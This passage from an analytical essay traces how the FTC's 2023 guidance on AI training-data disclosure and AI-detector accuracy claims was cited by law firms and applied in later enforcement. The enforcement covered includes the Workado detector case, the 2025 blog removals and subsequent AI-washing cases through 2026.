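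The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard xAI's appeal on November 18, 2026, and had published no decision by November 28. AB 2013 remains in effect. California's defense resembles Atleson's first reason, since the state says the summaries help people compare systems and judge where biases or limitations might come from. The Knight First Amendment Institute agreed in its brief in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) that transparency laws can help users make informed decisions. xAI replies that even a partial list of sources could reveal useful information to competitors. That may show the information is valuable to rivals, but it doesn't show whether customers would use it.

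Customers can learn little from the summaries published so far. OpenAI's summary groups its data into broad categories such as public material, data from partnerships and synthetic data. That isn't enough detail for an illustrator to look up a drawing or a business to estimate its risk of infringement. The law requires companies to answer Atleson's question of "whether" the data includes protected works, but it leaves "the extent" vague.

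A second California bill, AB 412, would require developers to identify the copyrighted works they trained on. Lawmakers were considering it again in June 2026. Techdirt's *California's AB 412 Still Demands AI Developers Do The Impossible* (2026) objected that month that the information needed often does not exist and that nobody could realistically obtain it. A work-by-work list may well be impractical for text and images gathered from the web. Developers could more easily name the large collections of books, music or pictures they used, which would give a business some idea of its exposure.

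## How were the posts cited, and what followed?

The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit published a client note on the ownership post the day after it appeared, and at least four other firms summarized the post. The firms agreed on most of its advice but differed over the phrase "may need to", which Atleson had used about telling customers whether training data includes protected material.

Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Issues Informal Guidance On Promoting Digital Products* (2023) and Baker Botts's *The FTC Is Looking For "Deceptive Practices"* both quoted the phrase. Baker Botts called the post "a window into the role the FTC might play" as AI develops, and Baker McKenzie described its contents as "reminders and recommendations".

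Kelley Drye's *FTC Warns That Deceptive AI Content Ownership Claims Violate the FTC Act* uses firmer wording. It says that products trained on protected content "should disclose that their outputs may include IP" and that silence may be deceptive. Atleson had advised telling customers what the training data contained, not what the output might contain. Kelley Drye's version suits his reasons better than his own recommendation did.

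In *Creativity and Technology*, Culp, Cheung and colleagues at the law firm Fenwick told companies to "consider whether it makes sense to disclose" and whether silence would be deceptive. They also made a point that Atleson had not discussed, that telling customers about copyrighted training data might lower the risk of an FTC case but make a lawsuit from the copyright owners more likely.

Fenwick's later checklist, *Top 10 Best Practices for Ethical and Transparent AI Product Advertising*, omits that hesitation from its fifth heading, "Evaluate and disclose the extent training data uses protected materials." A client who read only the ten headings would see a duty that Atleson never stated. The text under the heading still tells companies to balance regulatory risks against intellectual property risks, which makes little sense if they have already decided to disclose. Fenwick also wrote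 that the FTC "has made it clear" that this information could influence customers, whereas Atleson had said only that it "could be relevant" to their decisions.

The lawyers sometimes relaxed Atleson's advice. He told platforms not to change their terms after creators sign up. Culp and colleagues said platforms should disclose important changes and get creators' affirmative consent, which is more realistic for a service that expects to operate for years. They were stricter about labels, suggesting that almost any use of AI in creative work might need one if consumers would otherwise think a person had made it.

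### The comment to the Copyright Office

In October 2023, two months after the ownership post, the FTC addressed several of the same questions in a comment to the US Copyright Office's inquiry into AI. According to Hogan Lovells, the FTC said that creators may suffer when companies train AI on their work without consent, and that consumers may suffer when they cannot tell whether AI made something. The FTC attached the transcript of a roundtable it had held that month, where musicians, authors, actors and other creative workers complained about training without consent and opt-out systems that did not work well.

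In the comment, the FTC took a bolder position on intellectual property than Atleson had. It argued that using pirated material, or misusing copyrighted material, could be an unfair practice or an "unfair method of competition", a separate Section 5 ground concerning harm to competition. It added that "conduct that may be consistent with copyright laws nevertheless may violate Section 5".

In *Generative AI*, a law review article, Stout, Sperry and Ramakrishnan argue that this approach would put copyright law in conflict with consumer protection and competition law, and weaken the incentives to innovate and compete that both are meant to protect. They worry that a developer could persuade a court that its training was fair use, a defense that excuses some unlicensed copying, and then face an FTC case over the same training. They say licensing everything in advance is impractical because models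 train on billions of fragments, each worth very little. They would prefer regulators to concentrate on outputs that copy protected work.

The objection is serious for the Copyright Office comment but much weaker against the ownership post. Atleson asked companies to tell customers about protected material, and a company can do that whether or not a court later finds its training lawful.

### Few citations of "Watching the detectives"

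The detector post drew much less notice. Searches of the open web for its title turn up no law-firm note, article or speech that cites it, although scholarly databases may contain some citations. The most likely reason is its smaller audience, since few companies sell AI detectors and many sell digital products.

FTC officials had occasions to cite the post on AI detectors, but *A Progress Report on Key Priorities, and a Warning on AI Self-Regulation* (2023) does not mention it. Levine, who directed the agency's Bureau of Consumer Protection, gave this speech in September to the National Advertising Division, an industry body that reviews disputed advertisements. He said the FTC had "made clear that AI claims need to be substantiated", and supported this with its case against WealthPress, an investment-advice company that advertised a money-making algorithm. A footnote refers to "numerous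 blog posts" on AI but gives only Atleson's February post as an example. Levine did not cite the ownership post either, though he listed creators' rights among the issues where people did not yet agree on what AI policy should achieve.

Atleson contributed to the FTC staff post *AI and the Risk of Consumer Harm* in January 2025. It links to *The Luring Test* and *Succor borne every minute* but to neither of the summer 2023 posts. It also links to staff advice from February 2024 against quietly changing terms of service, a practice the ownership post had warned about.

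By 2025 lawyers could cite an FTC case on AI detectors, which was better authority than a blog post. Norton Rose Fulbright's *Substantiate AI detection claims* (2025) told clients that the FTC had made its position on such claims clear on April 28, 2025, the day it announced its case against Workado.

### The Workado case

Workado, formerly Content at Scale, advertised its AI Content Detector as 98% accurate at telling AI text from human writing. When the FTC announced its complaint, it said independent testing had found the detector 53% accurate on general-purpose text. Workado claimed to have trained the detector on a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries, but the FTC alleged that the underlying model could classify only academic writing effectively.

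Truth in Advertising, a nonprofit that monitors marketing, quotes the complaint in more detail. The model had been trained on abstracts of scholarly articles. Workado had not created, trained or fine-tuned it, and had not tested whether it was equally accurate on the marketing copy and other plain text that customers usually submitted. The FTC did not need to decide how accurate a detector ought to be, because Workado had no evidence that its accuracy figure held for that kind of writing. Atleson had warned in February 2023 about performance claims that hold only under certain conditions, and Workado's claim was a very clear example.

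Accounts differ on what the 53% measures. The FTC called it an accuracy rate, which would cover human text as well as AI text. Truth in Advertising gives the figure as 53.2% and describes it as the share of AI-generated text that the detector identified. Christopher Mufarrige, who now heads the Bureau of Consumer Protection, said the product "did no better than a coin toss". If 53% is the overall accuracy, his comparison is nearly correct, because a coin would be right about half the time on any mix of documents. But a detector that caught 53% of AI text and almost never flagged human text would be far more useful than a coin.

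Truth in Advertising says that some customers were marketers who used the tool on their own AI-generated copy, rewriting the sentences it flagged to produce what Workado called "undetectable AI content". If the tool missed a sentence, they would publish text that a better detector might catch.

The FTC proposed a consent order, a settlement that binds the company's future conduct, along with the complaint. Goodman and Metrey (2025), in *FTC Issues Final Order Against AI Developer Over False Accuracy Claims*, date the final version to August 2025. The commissioners approved it 3–0, as they had the proposal. Under the terms that the FTC published, Workado must:

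- make no claim about how well an AI detection product works unless the claim is not misleading and the company has competent and reliable evidence when it makes it;
- keep that evidence;
- email eligible customers about the settlement;
- report on its compliance one year after the order and annually for three more years.

Workado did not have to pay anything, though each violation of the order could bring a civil penalty of up to $53,088. The order sets no minimum accuracy, so Workado could keep selling a detector that is right 53% of the time as long as the company did not advertise it as more accurate than that.

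In a public comment, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2025) supported the settlement but asked the FTC to make Workado submit its accuracy claims to an independent auditor, and to treat this kind of conduct as unfair as well as deceptive. The published terms include no audit. An auditor would have helped, because the order lets Workado choose its own tests, and a company can score well by choosing easy documents. However, audits cost money, and Workado would have to keep repeating them.

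The case for an unfairness charge is weaker for Workado's customers alone. They saw a false number and relied on it, which a deception charge covers without proof of substantial injury. Unfairness would add more for people who never saw the advertising, such as a student or freelance writer whom a customer accuses because of a false flag. The FTC has pursued similar harm before. It alleged, in a case its January 2025 staff post describes, that the pharmacy chain Rite Aid used facial recognition that wrongly tagged shoppers as shoplifters, without taking reasonable steps to test its accuracy or track false positives. Rite Aid was using the technology, not selling it, so the closest equivalent would be a case against a business that punished people because a detector flagged their writing.

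Neither of the FTC's announcements about Workado mentions "Watching the detectives". The lead lawyer on the case worked in the agency's Northwest Region, while Atleson was in the Division of Advertising Practices. Atleson wrote in a 2025 article that the case was apparently the first federal action over claims that a tool could detect AI output. The article cites FTC blog posts from 2014 and 2024, but not his own from July 2023. The case applies the same rule as his post, but nothing in these documents suggests that the post caused it. Such advertising also continued after the post, as the FTC challenged claims about the detector's training that were on Workado's website in October 2023, three months later.

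### The removals of 2025

In March 2025, a month before the FTC announced the Workado case, Wired reported that the agency had removed more than 300 posts from its business blog. According to Engadget's *The FTC has removed all business blog posts from the Biden administration*, the blog then contained nothing published between December 21, 2020 and March 7, 2025. Both of Atleson's summer 2023 posts fall within that period, so both were offline if Engadget's description was complete, although the coverage does not name either.

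Some of the guidance soon reappeared. On April 28, the day of the Workado announcement, Hughes (2025) reported in *US FTC's guidance reappearing on website, COPPA enforcement emerges as priority* that eight posts about children's privacy were online again, along with statements on health data, cars and financial companies' cybersecurity. None of her examples came from the AI series.

It is unclear whether either of the summer 2023 posts was restored. *Can't lose what you never had* appears in a listing from the FTC's business blog, but the listing is undated and may predate the removals.

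The FTC removed more AI material later in 2025, including *AI and the Risk of Consumer Harm*, the January post Atleson had contributed to. Common Dreams' *Trump FTC Deletes Lina Khan-Era Blog Posts*, which drew on further reporting by Wired, said the agency gave no explanation. An unnamed FTC source told Wired that the removals raised "serious compliance concerns" under the Federal Records Act, which governs how agencies preserve and dispose of records, and the Open Government Data Act, which concerns public access to government data. Taking down a web page does not necessarily destroy the record, so the concern under the Federal Records Act depends on whether the FTC kept copies. Neither Engadget nor Common Dreams reported a court ruling on the removals.

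According to Wired, the FTC under President Biden put warning labels on older posts it disagreed with instead of removing them. Companies that see a label know the agency has changed its mind, but if the post is gone, they have to guess. That uncertainty matters more for the ownership post than for the detector post. Any advertising lawyer could work out the rule on accuracy claims from the substantiation policy, but Atleson's advice on training data had no precedent as firm.

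### Enforcement under new leadership

The FTC kept suing companies over false or unsupported marketing claims about AI, often called AI washing. Atleson, who had by then moved to DLA Piper, wrote in August 2025 that the new chair, Andrew Ferguson, had supported the four most recent cases. The White House had just told the agency to review investigations and orders based on legal theories that "unduly burden AI innovation". Atleson expected ordinary deceptive-marketing cases to fall outside that review.

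He was right about the ordinary cases, but the FTC gave up a more ambitious one. In December 2025 it vacated its order against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce customer reviews. It had accused Rytr of supplying others with the means to deceive, a charge it now criticized as too broad. The reversal weakens the warning in Atleson's March 2023 post about tools "effectively designed to deceive". Frankfurt Kurnit's *No More Rytr's Block* concluded that Ferguson's FTC might not go beyond established precedent as his predecessor's had, and contrasted Rytr with DoNotPay, a company the agency had pursued over unsupported claims about what its "robot lawyer" could do. The Workado case falls within established precedent, but a case over undisclosed training data probably would not.

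Yet on July 1, 2026, the FTC proposed an adventurous theory of its own when it asked for comments on a statement about the "suppression of accuracy" in AI systems, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement* (2026). The FTC argues that a company may deceive customers if it distorts a system's output for undisclosed ideological reasons, because this may conflict with explicit or implicit claims about what the system is good for. Atleson's argument about training data also depended on an implied claim that was misleading because of what the company did not disclose. The subjects are very different, but if the FTC accepts this reasoning about ideological aims, it cannot easily dismiss it when a company does not disclose its training data.

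Atleson has continued to write about some of his 2023 themes in private practice. In the August 2025 article, he warned sellers against remotely switching off promised features or adding subscription fees later, which he called "shill it then kill it" behavior. He had made the same complaint about connected products in the ownership post. He also counted at least 13 FTC cases since 2023 over deceptive claims about AI or other automated tools.

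DLA Piper's *FTC AI-washing action underscores enforcement in business-to-business context* (2026) also counts 13 cases, but its count begins in 2024, so the matching totals do not show that enforcement had stopped. The thirteenth, announced on May 21, 2026, was against CMG Media Corporation and two smaller marketing firms. They had sold small businesses an AI service called "Active Listening", which supposedly picked up conversations through smart devices and used them to target advertisements. The FTC alleged that they had no such tool and were reselling email lists bought from data brokers at a large markup. The three companies agreed to pay $930,000, which the agency said it would use to compensate customers.

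Seven of the last eight cases in DLA Piper's count involved claims made to other businesses. In the CMG case, the FTC also used the charge it had abandoned against Rytr, but in a traditional way that the commissioners had endorsed when they vacated the Rytr order. It accused the two smaller firms of giving CMG deceptive marketing materials to use on its customers.
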